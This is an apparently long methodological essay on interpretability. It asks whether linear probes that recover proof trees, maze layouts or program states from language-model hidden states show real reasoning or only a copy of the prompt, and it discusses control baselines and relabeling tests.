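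The researchers probed a single token, the marker that opens the path, which comes after the whole maze description. They used a separate linear probe for each cell and each of four directions to predict whether there was a wall. In their best model, which has 12 layers, the probes worked best at layer 2. From that one hidden state, they reconstructed entire mazes with an average accuracy above 90%. Part of this accuracy is trivial because the outer walls are always there, so on a 6-by-6 grid, 24 of the 144 probes can be right by always predicting a wall.

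These probes recover the maze's listed connections, which the model has gathered from scattered places into one vector. They don't test for the path, so reconstructing the maze doesn't show that the model has already solved it. Recovering the three links in Anne's prompt could likewise be mistaken for evidence that the model has solved the problem.

A smaller model, trained only on mazes without forks, had no clear linear representation of the maze. In the better model, the maze became easier to decode during the periods of training when performance improved most. Ivanitskiy and colleagues called this "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the representation plays a causal role.

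Several of the same researchers later found stronger evidence in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), which studied two models that solved about 95% of their mazes. Attention heads in the first layer gather each listed connection at the semicolon that follows it. When the researchers switched a connection on or off internally, the model's path could change as if the maze had changed. The models were relying on a record of the input, so a successful causal test can show that a model uses a structure without showing that the model derived it.

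### Heights that follow from sentence form

The ProofWriter trees that Hou and colleagues used involve at most one rule, so a statement's height probably follows from whether it is a fact or a rule. The paper never states that every statement at height 0 is a fact and every statement at height 1 is a rule, but a proof with one rule contains only that rule and the facts beneath it. The longer proof about Erin also has the fact at the bottom and both rules above it.

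Facts and rules also look different. A fact such as "Anne is kind" is short and names one individual. A rule contains "if" and "then", or makes a general statement such as "All smart people are red". A program that used only these differences could get the heights right without reading the question.

The height probe takes only attention weights as input, not words, so it could detect the difference only if the attention weights reflect it. That is plausible, because a model trained on ordinary text may well attend differently to a conditional than to a plain statement, whether or not it is working on a proof. Hou and colleagues don't discuss this explanation, which is an inference from their setup, but it would account for two odd features of their results.

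On prompts with two statements, one fact and one rule, the probe got a perfect height score with LLaMA and also with a random copy of it. A random network hasn't built a proof, so the probe must be telling the two sentences apart by something as basic as length or position. With four or more statements, F1 on the random copy falls to between 44 and 55, so on those prompts the probe does depend on what LLaMA learned in training.

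The other is the gap in long prompts between the high height score and the low usefulness score. It would be strange if the attention patterns clearly showed a statement's place in the proof but barely showed whether it belongs to the proof. The gap would be expected if the height probe only separates facts from rules, because the probe receives only the useful statements, and telling a fact from a rule doesn't require knowing which statements are useful.

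Word overlap could also help explain the usefulness scores. When an answer only has to be looked up, the useful statement either repeats the question or directly contradicts it. 4-shot LLaMA had its highest ProofWriter usefulness score on these problems.

Two findings fit this explanation less well. The rule at height 1 becomes identifiable only in the middle layers, although the word "if" is there from the start. Accuracy also tended to correlate with the height score. Prompt length could produce some of that correlation, since longer prompts lower both. But the usefulness score falls even more steeply with length, and its correlation with accuracy was much weaker.

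A direct check would be to run the height probe on the irrelevant statements. If it placed irrelevant facts at height 0 and irrelevant rules at height 1, it would be detecting sentence form.

### Statements that the experimenter supplies

The same objection doesn't apply to Reasoning DAG Probing, because rules are not nodes in its graphs. But the labels may leak in another way. Zhong and colleagues get a hidden state for "Fiona is green" by adding that sentence to the input, so the model doesn't have to derive it.

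An appended premise such as "Fiona is cold" repeats one of the stated facts word for word, while an appended derived conclusion does not. Transformers are good at detecting repeats. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the best-known component researchers have found across many transformers is the induction head, an attention head that helps the model continue a sequence it has seen before.

Repetition separates premises from conclusions, and so separates many shallow statements from deeper ones. It is an imperfect guide to depth, because a premise that enters the proof at a late step is deeper than one that starts the longest chain. It also doesn't put the conclusions in order, but the wording of the rules could. "If someone is cold then they are green" and "Green people are young" share the word "green", so matching words places "young" two links after "cold". This works whether or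 not Fiona is cold, because it follows the premise graph without proving anything about her.

The experimenter also selects the appended statements, all from the annotated proof, so the probes never have to reject a false or irrelevant one. The main experiment leaves the question out of the input, so the hidden states for "Fiona is green" can't depend on whether someone is going to ask if Fiona is nice. In that experiment, the probe can recover only the statement's place among everything that the facts and rules connect, not a proof that the model built to answer the question.

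Once the statements are ranked correctly by depth, most of the links follow. In the test set, 5,425 of the 6,598 directly linked pairs of statements are at neighboring depths. Linking every pair at neighboring depths and no others would recover 82% of the real links, and about 90% of the links made would be correct, which gives an F1 of about 0.86. So a good reconstruction adds only limited evidence beyond a good depth ranking.

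The baselines don't rule these cues out. The baseline without the facts and rules also lacks the earlier copy of each premise and all the wording of the rules, so its low scores are expected whether the probe detects reasoning or reads back the prompt.

These objections are also inferences from the method, and Zhong and colleagues did not test them. One of their results counts against the simplest version, that the probes only detect repeated sentences. A model should be able to detect a repeated sentence in its early layers, yet the probes kept improving well into Qwen3-14B's middle layers. The model took many layers to compute what the probes read there, though it could still be the premise graph.

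### Text that the model has already written

Once a model starts to write, its own words become part of its input, so its hidden states at any point are a fixed function of the prompt and everything written so far. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that training a probe on those states selects a function but adds no information.

This complicates the finding that the graph becomes clearer during generations that end correctly. A correct generation is likely to contain the steps of the proof, often in a sensible order. When Zhong and colleagues then append "Fiona is green", they may be repeating a sentence the model wrote a few lines earlier, right after the fact it follows from. An incorrect generation is more likely to skip steps or include wrong ones, which would keep the score flat.

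Zhong and colleagues' second method depends even more on the written text, because it reads the hidden states at the model's own mentions of each statement. A useful baseline would be a program that predicts the graph from the order in which statements first appear in the text. They don't report one, so it's unclear how much the hidden states add to what a reader could learn from the text.

Hidden states also contain information about what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested whether this information can make a probe wrongly indicate that the model has settled on an answer. Their main task, DecisionDepth, consists of synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. Each candidate appears once, in the same role, so the puzzle's surface features don't reveal the answer.

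The models wrote out their reasoning before answering. In generations that ended correctly, the researchers found the first place where the model named a wrong candidate before naming the right one. They took the hidden state of the token just before that name and trained two probes of the same kind on it. One predicted the candidate about to appear, and the other predicted the final answer.

| Model and task | Next candidate named (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
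|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The last row uses a public reasoning benchmark and includes some positions after the model had named the right answer. In all three cases, the probes could read the next name far better than the final answer.

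The answer probe did succeed elsewhere, but mainly just before the model wrote the answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, its accuracy rose from 0.182 at sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer to 0.393 at four tokens before and 0.857 at one token before. Two tokens after the name, it had fallen to 0.389. The probe may just have detected the next word at its peak, so the peak alone doesn't show that the model had already settled on an answer.

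To check whether the answer probe was too weak, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the hidden states. At a tenth of full strength, this signal raised the probe's accuracy in Qwen3.5-4B from 0.221 to 0.317. The probe could therefore detect that signal, but the model might represent the answer in some other way.

They also report a clear counterexample. They applied a probe that reads the whole text so far to Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The probe could predict both the final answer and the next option mentioned, but it was much better at the final answer, with accuracy 0.628 above the baseline compared with 0.230 for the next option. It could predict the final answer before the model had mentioned any option. When the model was going to answer wrongly, the probe usually predicted that wrong answer, so it wasn't just finding the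 correct option in the question.

The model, task, probe and choice of positions all differ between the two settings. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but some of the probes didn't train properly, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

An earlier paper, *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), also found that answers to MMLU questions are readable early. The researchers could decode DeepSeek-R1's final answer well above chance before its written reasoning began. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, the answer became decodable much more gradually.

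Even then, the model may not have settled on that answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tracked which answer the model itself favored as it wrote. That preference changed substantially and usually settled on the correct answer only near the end.

Han and colleagues could not show what drives the final answer. They tried steering Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states toward a different answer, but this changed none of 400 answers, and they treated the result as a failed method rather than a finding. In an exploratory test, they replaced the hidden state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The next name changed accordingly in 70% of cases, but the final answer almost never changed.

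None of these experiments involves proof trees, but the same ambiguity affects probes that read a statement while the model is writing it. The hidden states inside "Fiona is green" help produce the word "green" and the text after it. If the next sentence is "So Fiona is young", a probe may detect the link between the two sentences because the model is about to write the second one.

### A task with no graph in the prompt

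Most of these objections don't apply to the number task, because its prompt states no links and GPT-2 writes nothing before its answer. The only property of the text that could reveal the tree is the size of the numbers.

A number's size alone partly predicts whether it is among the smallest in its list. If the numbers are drawn uniformly from a fixed range, the best single cutoff for picking out the two smallest of 16 gives a macro F1 of about 0.86. The usefulness probe reached 0.97 with finetuned GPT-2, compared with 0.52 before finetuning. The attention patterns must therefore reflect comparisons within each list. A record of the input can't explain the increase either, because the input was the same before and after finetuning.

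The height score is weaker evidence here. The number at the top of the tree is the answer, which the model is about to output. The jump in the height score after finetuning may just reflect that GPT-2 now finds the right number and outputs it.

The usefulness score is harder to explain this way. When k is 8, seven of the eight useful numbers never appear in the output, but the score still rose sharply with finetuning.

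The number task shows that Hou and colleagues' probe can detect something a model has computed, but not that it does so on ProofWriter, where the prompt states the graph. Finetuning made LLaMA's ProofWriter answers perfect but left the usefulness score low in long prompts. The height score rose, but sentence form could explain that score.

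## Does the structure come from the prompt or from training?

If a probe only recovers information from the prompt, it should score nearly as well on something simpler than a trained language model. Researchers can check this by removing, for example, the correct labels, part of the text or the model's training, and running the probe again. These controls rule out different explanations, and some don't test whether the prompt supplied the graph.

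### Random labels

The easiest control is to keep the hidden states, shuffle the correct labels among them, and train the same kind of probe again. If the probe's score stays high, it can't come from a real relation between the hidden states and the labels. Zhong and colleagues ran this control on Qwen3-14B. The correlations for depth and distance stayed near zero at every layer, and the adjacency F1 was close to that of random guessing.

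They fairly conclude that the probe's success depends on a real match between the hidden states and the proof graph. But shuffling the labels breaks every connection between prompt and label, including those that simple word matching could exploit, so a program that only matched words would also fail. This result therefore doesn't favor either view.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a version that also catches memorization. In their control task for parts of speech, they assign each distinct word one random label and use it throughout the data. If "walk" is assigned "adjective", every "walk" is labeled an adjective. The labels are meaningless, but a probe can still learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. They found that linear probes for parts of speech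 were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

For ProofWriter, a control task could assign "Fiona is green" the same random depth in every problem where it appears. The dataset draws on small pools of names and attributes, so many statements recur and a probe could memorize them. Neither proof-tree study ran such a test. Hou and colleagues call their baseline a control task, but it keeps the correct labels and uses a random network instead.

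Pimentel and colleagues criticize control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in a control task, so the best solution is pure memorization. Control tasks would match proofs even less well, since a statement's depth depends on the rest of the problem. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions control tasks. It reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This was the worst selectivity in the comparison, although another test had ranked the same probe as the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Hidden states also encode each word's identity, which helps with any labels that depend on the word.

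A more targeted control shuffles labels only within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but breaks any other link between state and label. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

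Zhong and colleagues could apply the same idea to proof trees by shuffling depths among derived conclusions only. If the probe still did better on the real depths than on the shuffled ones, it would be detecting more than whether a statement repeats one in the prompt. The control would probably be useless on the ProofWriter problems that Hou and colleagues used. If every fact in a tree has height 0 and every rule has height 1, shuffling within facts and within rules changes no labels.

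### Less text, or text without a model

Zhong and colleagues also tested each statement without the facts and rules. Given only "Fiona is green", the probes still found a weak signal that hardly changed from layer to layer. A second baseline, which replaced the hidden states with a bag of words (a record of which words occur, ignoring their order), scored even lower. Both baselines did slightly better on the GSM8K math problems, probably because the wording of those statements contains more clues.

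These results rule out the explanation that certain words or statements tend to appear at certain depths. But neither baseline can capture a link between sentences. One uses a statement without the rules, and the other uses a bag of words, which is the same for "Green people are young" and "Young people are green". Zhong and colleagues conclude that the structure doesn't come from "shallow textual features", but they tested only these two kinds.

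A stricter control is a program that sees the whole text but doesn't use the model. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) explains why this matters for probes that try to detect whether a model saw a text during training. In several common test sets, the seen and unseen texts come from different dates, so a "blind" classifier can separate them by topic and style. One earlier probe scored 69.8 on such a set, where chance is 50, but only 54.0 and 51.9 when the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset. Braun therefore compares a probe with the best classifier possible from the text differences alone. That baseline is itself an estimate, and accounting for its uncertainty raised the p-value of Braun's one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

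Sometimes the text baseline beats the probe. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) described small graphs to the model Gemma-4-31B and asked it to choose between two routes. Sion then used a probe to identify the second state on the route the model had not chosen. The probe was right for both graphs in a matched pair 2.0% of the time, compared with about 2.8% for guessing. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, without tracing any route, reached 19.5%.

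Sion had already dropped an earlier target, the last state on the unchosen route. In all 300 pilot graphs, that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program could find it from that number alone. Sion also included an elimination baseline, which identifies four other states and guesses between the remaining two. All of these are reconstruction baselines, meaning attempts to work out the probe's target from other available information.

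A reconstruction baseline for ProofWriter could not use full forward chaining, because a program that derives everything would get every depth right. One simple option is to link each condition of a rule to its conclusion and count the fewest links from the person's stated attributes to each conclusion, without checking whether all of a rule's conditions hold.

On Fiona's problem, this program puts "cold" at 0, "green" at 1, "young", "smart" and "nice" at 2, and "red" at 3. The annotated order is cold, green, young, smart, red, nice. The Spearman correlation between the two is 0.82, although the program proves nothing. Its main error is placing "nice" too early, because it follows the link from "green" before reaching "red", which the same rule also requires. This is only one problem, so the result may not hold on the full dataset. Neither study reports a baseline of this kind. A useful test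 would compare the program with a probe on the conclusions of rules with several conditions.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

An untrained network has the same architecture as the real model and receives the whole prompt, but its weights are random. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the most detailed case for using one as a control. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper uses "dead salmon" to mean any analysis that returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

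The paper's overall argument is that researchers should treat explanations of a network as statistical estimates, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same data equally well. It calls ruling out dead salmon a "low bar", and proposes a test with three steps:

1. Train a probe on the real model and record its score.
2. Reinitialize the network at random B times, and train a new probe on each random copy.
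3. Count how many random copies score at least as high as the real model, and compute

p = (1 + that count) / (B + 1)

The experiments used 100 random copies, so p is 1/101, or about 0.01, if none of them matches the real model, and 10/101, or about 0.10, if nine do. With no matches, 20 copies would be enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The first experiment probed BERT for whether each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, though the gap grew toward the later layers. In a second experiment, on parts of speech, only the middle layers stayed above the random copies.

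The third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from the hidden states of Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better, and by the last layer the real model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies. So training the layers added spatial information in a usable form, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

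The part-of-speech result shows why the choice of baseline matters. According to the paper, a comparison with guessing doesn't separate structure already in the input from structure the model computed. The layers that failed the test still contain plenty of information about parts of speech, because the words themselves supply it and it survives random processing. The important measure is how much the trained model adds. Similarly, an above-guessing score for a proof tree could come entirely from the facts and rules in the prompt.

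### What random layers do to a prompt

A network with random weights can still be useful because it loses very little of its input. Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that different sentences produce different hidden states. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* cites a later proof that this almost surely holds for the last token's hidden state at any layer of a randomly initialized transformer, and that training never gives two prompts the same state.

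Untrained layers also mix information between tokens. An attention head with random parameters spreads its attention weight fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so the last token receives some information from every fact and rule.

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze the inner layers of small transformers at random values and trained only the vectors that encode the input and the final layer that produces the output. (This is Ziqian Zhong, not Tianjun Zhong of the DAG study.) In one task, a lookup, the model is given "a 1 b 2 c 3 d 4 b" and must return 2, the value that follows the earlier "b". The networks reached 100% accuracy on this task and on adding ten-digit numbers. On the lookup task, their attention patterns resembled the induction heads of fully trained models.

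A probe on an untrained network is at a disadvantage because no training has adapted the input vectors to the task. The closest comparison is the experiment in which Zhong and Andreas trained only the final readout. Accuracy fell to 17.7% on the lookup task and 27.3% on addition. It was still 92.3% for judging whether a string of parentheses is balanced, perhaps because a rough count of each kind of parenthesis is often enough to get the right answer.

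This suggests that untrained networks are a strong baseline for properties that depend on a rough tally of the input, but a weak one for properties that require matching one item with another. Proof structure depends on matching, so an untrained network would probably do badly at it, and beating one would be a fairly weak result.

### The controls in the two proof-tree studies

| Control | What a much higher real score rules out | What it leaves open | Used by |
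|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A score with no real relation to the labels | Any real pattern in the prompt | Zhong and colleagues |
| Control task with fixed random labels | Memorizing which statement has which label | Any pattern that depends on the whole prompt | Neither |
| Statement without its facts and rules | Clues within the statement | Repetition and links between sentences | Zhong and colleagues |
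| Bag of words | Clues from which words occur | Word order and the direction of rules | Zhong and colleagues |
| Program that matches words across the whole text | The patterns that the program can find | Subtler patterns in the text | Neither |
| Untrained network with the full prompt | What the architecture passes on without training | Anything learned in training, including better copying | Hou and colleagues |

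Hou and colleagues used the most demanding control in either study, and their results show why it was needed. When k is 2 in the number task, the height probe must decide which of two numbers is larger. Guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5, but the probe reached 0.73 on an untrained GPT-2. Compared only with guessing, that score would have looked like evidence of reasoning. Each number may leave a recognizable trace in random attention weights, so the probe could learn which traces tend to belong to larger numbers.

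The researchers report a single baseline figure for each setting, without the spread across random networks. They got roughly the same results when they repeated their experiments with other random seeds. The spread hardly matters for LLaMA's height scores, where the gap to the random copy is usually around 0.4, but it could matter for 4-shot LLaMA's usefulness score in prompts with 24 statements, where the gap is about 0.05.

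A copy of LLaMA with random weights has also never learned English, so the real LLaMA could beat it on height just by telling facts from rules. A better comparison would be a trained LLaMA that can't do the task. LLaMA performed at chance without solved examples, so Hou and colleagues could have used it in that setting, but they report no probing scores for it. If the height score stayed high there, sentence form would be the likely explanation, whereas a low score, like GPT-2's before finetuning, would make the case for reasoning much stronger.

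Zhong and colleagues use pretrained models in all their experiments and don't report results for an untrained network given the full facts and rules. Their controls support the claim that the probes need the surrounding facts and rules, but not that the model did more than pass them on. The rise in scores from the first layer to about layer 25 doesn't settle this, because layers with random weights would also mix the facts and rules into each statement's hidden states.

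An untrained Qwen3 would probably score well below the trained one, because a trained readout did poorly at lookup in random networks. The missing control therefore seems unlikely to overturn the result, but without it we can't tell how much of the score is due to training. A fully random network and one that keeps the trained embeddings would both be worth testing, as in the place-name experiment.

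*Inside the Loop* (2026) uses an untrained control on a related problem. Its small transformers must follow a chain of links through a random permutation, and it uses probes to predict which node the model has reached after each hop. No permutation appeared in both the training and test data for the probes.

### Could the probe be doing the work?

A probe may still be computing its target from other information in the hidden states. Selectivity is one check for this, and Voita and Titov (2020) propose another in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who has the hidden states. A complicated probe takes more bits to describe, so a good score counts for less if it depends on a lot of computation in the probe.

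Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this directly in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*. They gave the model Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers, such as 327 + 471, and probed its hidden states at the equals sign. They used 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong. Three kinds of probe predicted the first digit of the model's own answer with about 92% accuracy in the last layers. The same kinds of probe were also over 90% accurate when trained on the correct answer instead, even though the model's answer was often wrong.

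Either the model holds the correct answer and fails to output it, or the probe is doing the addition. To find out which, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5 to read the digits of the two input numbers, which they did with 88% to 100% accuracy. But no probe at that layer could predict the sum well, and accuracy on the sum became high only much deeper in the model. If the probes were doing the addition, they should have predicted the sum well as soon as both numbers were readable.

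This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but weaker evidence against the possibility that a probe finishes a calculation the model has partly done. A probe with 560 training examples might fail to learn addition from the digits at layer 5 but still complete a half-finished sum at layer 20. Sun and colleagues are similarly cautious and conclude that the probes probably refine "partial, noisy information" about the result.

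Their study also shows that a probe can be too simple. A linear probe that placed the ten digits along a line failed at every layer, but a probe that arranged them in a circle succeeded with only two lists of weights. A circle is closer to how the model represents digits.

Probe capacity is a smaller concern in the proof-tree studies. Zhong and colleagues' probes have a single list of weights, which is not enough to look up a rule and apply it. Hou and colleagues' classifier receives only one number per layer for each statement. Deeper statements also become readable in later layers than shallow ones, which resembles the arithmetic results. If the probes were building the graph themselves from facts and rules in the hidden states, there would be no obvious reason for this delay.

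So the model probably does most of the computation that makes the structure readable. In the arithmetic study, the model must do some addition, because copying can't turn 327 and 471 into 798. With a ProofWriter prompt, the model could just be gathering links that the rules already state.

### A better copy

Suppose a model has learned in training to connect each word with its earlier occurrences, because this helps it predict the next word. In Anne's prompt, it connects "kind" and "young" in the first rule with the two facts, and "quiet" in the second rule with "quiet" in the first. A simple probe can then recover all three links, though the model may never have derived that Anne is quiet. The probe could find the same links if the prompt said that Anne is not young, even though the first rule would then no longer show that she is quiet. The probe fails when the labels are shuffled, when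 the rules are missing and when the network is untrained, just as a probe on a reasoning model would. A program that matches words might equal the probe's score, but an equal score wouldn't show that the model had derived nothing, because copying and reasoning lead to the same tree on this prompt.

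## Does the readout change when the graph stays and the conclusion changes?

A same-graph counterfactual can help separate copying from reasoning because it compares two cases with the same links but different conclusions. A probe that gives the same result in both cases is probably tracking the links. If its result changes with the conclusions, the links alone can't explain the change.

Researchers can make this comparison by relabeling or by editing the prompt. Relabeling means keeping the hidden states a model has already produced and changing the labels, as if the same text had different consequences. Editing means changing a word or two of the prompt so that its consequences actually change, then running the model again.

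### The same programs with new meanings

The best-developed relabeling experiment uses computer programs instead of proofs. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) uses Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. The grids are 8 by 8 and contain obstacles and markers. The programs use five operations: move forward one space, turn right, turn left, put down a marker and pick one up. They have no loops or branches, so each operation leads to exactly one new state.

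They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations. Before each program, the training text showed five pairs of grids from before and after the program ran, but never the states in between. Given five new pairs, the model had to write a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. By the end of training it succeeded on 92.4% of test problems.

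Jin and Rinard recorded the model's hidden state, averaged over the layers, as it wrote each operation. They then trained probes to predict where the robot was at that point in the program relative to its start, which direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the three accuracies. In the second half of training, this score rose closely with the model's success at writing programs (R² = 0.904 for a linear probe).

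The robot's position partway through a program is like "Anne is quiet" because both follow from the text but don't appear in it. The list of operations is like the premise graph because anyone can write it down without working out where the robot goes.

The syntactic record hypothesis, which comes from this study, is that the hidden states hold only the starting grids and the operations so far, and that the probe learns to run the operations itself. The probe could learn this because its training labels give the robot's true position at every step.

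If that were right, Jin and Rinard argued, a new probe should be able to learn different meanings for the operations equally well from the same record. They tried two sets of new meanings:

| Operation in the program | Meaning in "flip" | Meaning in "adversarial" |
|---|---|---|
| pick up marker | pick up marker | turn right |
| put down marker | put down marker | turn left |
| turn right | turn left | move |
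| turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move | turn left |

Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". Under the original meanings, the robot ends one space to the east, facing east. Under "flip", it ends one space to the west, facing west. Under "adversarial", it moves one space north and then turns to face west.

For every program the model had written, they recomputed the robot's states under the new meanings, from the same starting grids. They left the hidden states unchanged and trained new probes to predict the new robot states. They call this a semantic probing intervention. To keep the comparison fair, they only reassigned meanings the language already had, without adding new ones such as diagonal jumps, and kept the rule that operations run one after another.

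### How far the scores fell

These are the scores for the robot's current state at the end of training:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so Jin and Rinard rejected the syntactic record hypothesis. The larger drop for "adversarial" also fits their view. Unless an obstacle gets in the way, "flip" only mirrors the robot's path, so a probe could easily recover the new state from the original one, which is harder to do for "adversarial".

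The test also exposed a false positive. Early in training the model kept writing the same few programs, and at one stage it answered every problem with nine "pick up marker" operations. The probes scored well at that stage because they had so little to learn. But they scored just as well with the "flip" meanings, so the apparent success disappeared when the researchers subtracted one score from the other.

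The drops are evidence that the hidden states hold more than a record, but they don't rule out a record. With two hidden layers, the probe still scored 80.6 for "flip", almost as high as for the real meanings. That score doesn't show whether the probe ran a stored list of operations or converted the original states into mirrored ones. So only the gap between the scores, about 2 to 12 points, is evidence that the model has worked out the robot's state, not the full 82.3.

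The probes could also predict future states. The probe with one hidden layer scored 72.5 for the robot's state two operations later, before the model had written those operations. It scored 69.1 for "flip" and 59.1 for "adversarial", so both gaps were about a point wider than for the current state. With the linear probe, both gaps were narrower.

### A causal account of relabeling

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, then asked when a drop like this is evidence about the language model. They treated the robot's unseen states as hidden causes in the process that generated the training text. The true meanings of the operations can raise a probe's score through the text that trained the language model, the labels that trained the probe, or the labels used to test it, and only the first route matters here.

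The direct way to isolate that route is to train a second language model on text generated with different meanings and see how well its hidden states predict the original robot states. Let acc(M, M′) be the accuracy when the language model learned from text with meanings M and the probe learned and was tested on labels with meanings M′. The effect of interest is then:

effect = acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

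Training a second model is expensive. Relabeling needs only the first model, but it measures a slightly different quantity:

drop = acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

The drop can't exceed the effect as long as acc(M, M′) is at least as high as acc(M′, M), so a positive drop then means a positive effect. Jin and Rinard also require acc(M′, M′) to be at least as high as acc(M, M), which rules out new meanings that are harder to learn. Both conditions hold if the new meanings are the old ones reshuffled in a way that leaves the task equally hard.

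Their "adversarial" meanings don't pass this test. In the original meanings, three of the five operations could change the robot's position or direction. In the "adversarial" ones, all five could, because the marker operations became turns. Part of the drop could therefore come from the task being harder.

They found another flaw in the earlier design. The probes ran on programs the model had written itself, with the final grids in view. Those grids followed from the original meanings, so they contained information about the robot's true path. The new experiment used random programs and replaced each final grid with a copy of the starting grid.

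The new reassignment did not change the marker operations. "Turn right" now meant turn left, "turn left" meant move, and "move" meant turn right. Scores still fell for all three kinds of probe. For states 6 to 10 operations into a program, which the training text could have shown as final grids, scores fell by about 12 points for the probe with one hidden layer and 15 for the probe with two. For earlier and later states, which the training text never showed, they fell by only about 4 and 7 points for the same two probes.

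By contrast, the original scores were lower for the states that training could have shown (about 48% and 51%) than for the others (about 52% and 58%). So the higher scores came with less evidence that the model had learned the meanings. A proof-tree probe could mislead in the same way, since a high score may just mean that the tree is easy to work out from a record.

Jin and Rinard also tried swapping only left and right, and the drop was close to zero. They attribute this to the labels being too similar, because the robot's path usually becomes its mirror image. On their account, one valid reassignment with a clear drop is enough, and a reassignment without one isn't evidence against the model. The result casts some doubt on the small "flip" drops in the earlier study, which may have come partly from the visible final grids.

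### Relabeling a proof

The same approach could work on ProofWriter. Researchers could, for example, keep the hidden states for a prompt containing "If someone is quiet then they are rich", but write new labels as if every rule were reversed, so that this one became "If someone is rich then they are quiet". If the hidden states only record which words each rule connects, the reversed labels should be as easy to learn as the real ones.

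But this fails with the labels that Zhong and colleagues use. In a simple chain where cold leads to green and green leads to young, reading backwards reverses the order of depth. Their depth probe is a single list of weights, so it can learn the reversed order by changing the sign of every weight, and its score won't drop. Their adjacency label doesn't change, because it marks two statements as linked whichever one leads to the other. As with the left-right swap, the result would be close to zero whatever the model had done.

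Labels for what follows from the stated facts would work better. Suppose Anne is quiet, kind people are quiet, and quiet people are rich. It follows that Anne is rich, but not that she is kind. If both rules are read backwards, it follows that she is kind, but not that she is rich. A record of the prompt supports both readings equally well, while a model that has drawn the conclusion should favor the normal one.

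The rules should have one condition each so that the task stays equally hard. Reading "kind and young people are quiet" backwards gives a rule with two conclusions, so more statements would follow from the rules. Another option is to swap the meanings of "and" and "or" in a dataset that uses both equally often.

The formal guarantee would still not carry over to a model like Qwen3. Jin and Rinard point out that relabeling depends on knowing what the training text would have been under the other meanings, which is hard outside an artificial language. For example, nobody knows what people would have written online if "if" meant "only if". The comparison would still be informative, but a drop might partly reflect ordinary habits of English.

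### Changing the prompt

Editing the prompt avoids this problem because the new conclusion is the real one. In Anne's case, researchers could negate a fact, swap "and" for "or", or reverse a rule. The two explanations make different predictions for each edit:

| Prompt | What follows | If the hidden states hold only an input record | If the model has performed the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Anne is quiet and rich | The three links are readable, with no stored result for "quiet" or "rich" | "Quiet" and "rich" are readable as true |
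| "Anne is not young" | Neither | Same links; only the record for "young" changes | "Quiet" and "rich" are no longer readable as true |
| "Anne is not young", and the first rule says "kind or young" | Anne is quiet and rich | Same links; the record now also has "or" | Both are readable as true again |
| Original facts, but the second rule says that rich people are quiet | Anne is quiet | Same pairs of linked words; only their order in the second rule changes | "Quiet" is readable as true and "rich" is not |

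Changing "and" to "or" in the original prompt would not change the conclusion, because Anne has both attributes. The edit matters only when one of the facts is false, so the third row builds on the second.

Reversing a rule flips the direction of one link in the premise graph, so it isn't strictly a same-graph counterfactual. It is still a useful check on an adjacency probe. The probe that Zhong and colleagues use ignores direction, so it could score perfectly on both versions of the rule without any information about which attribute leads to which.

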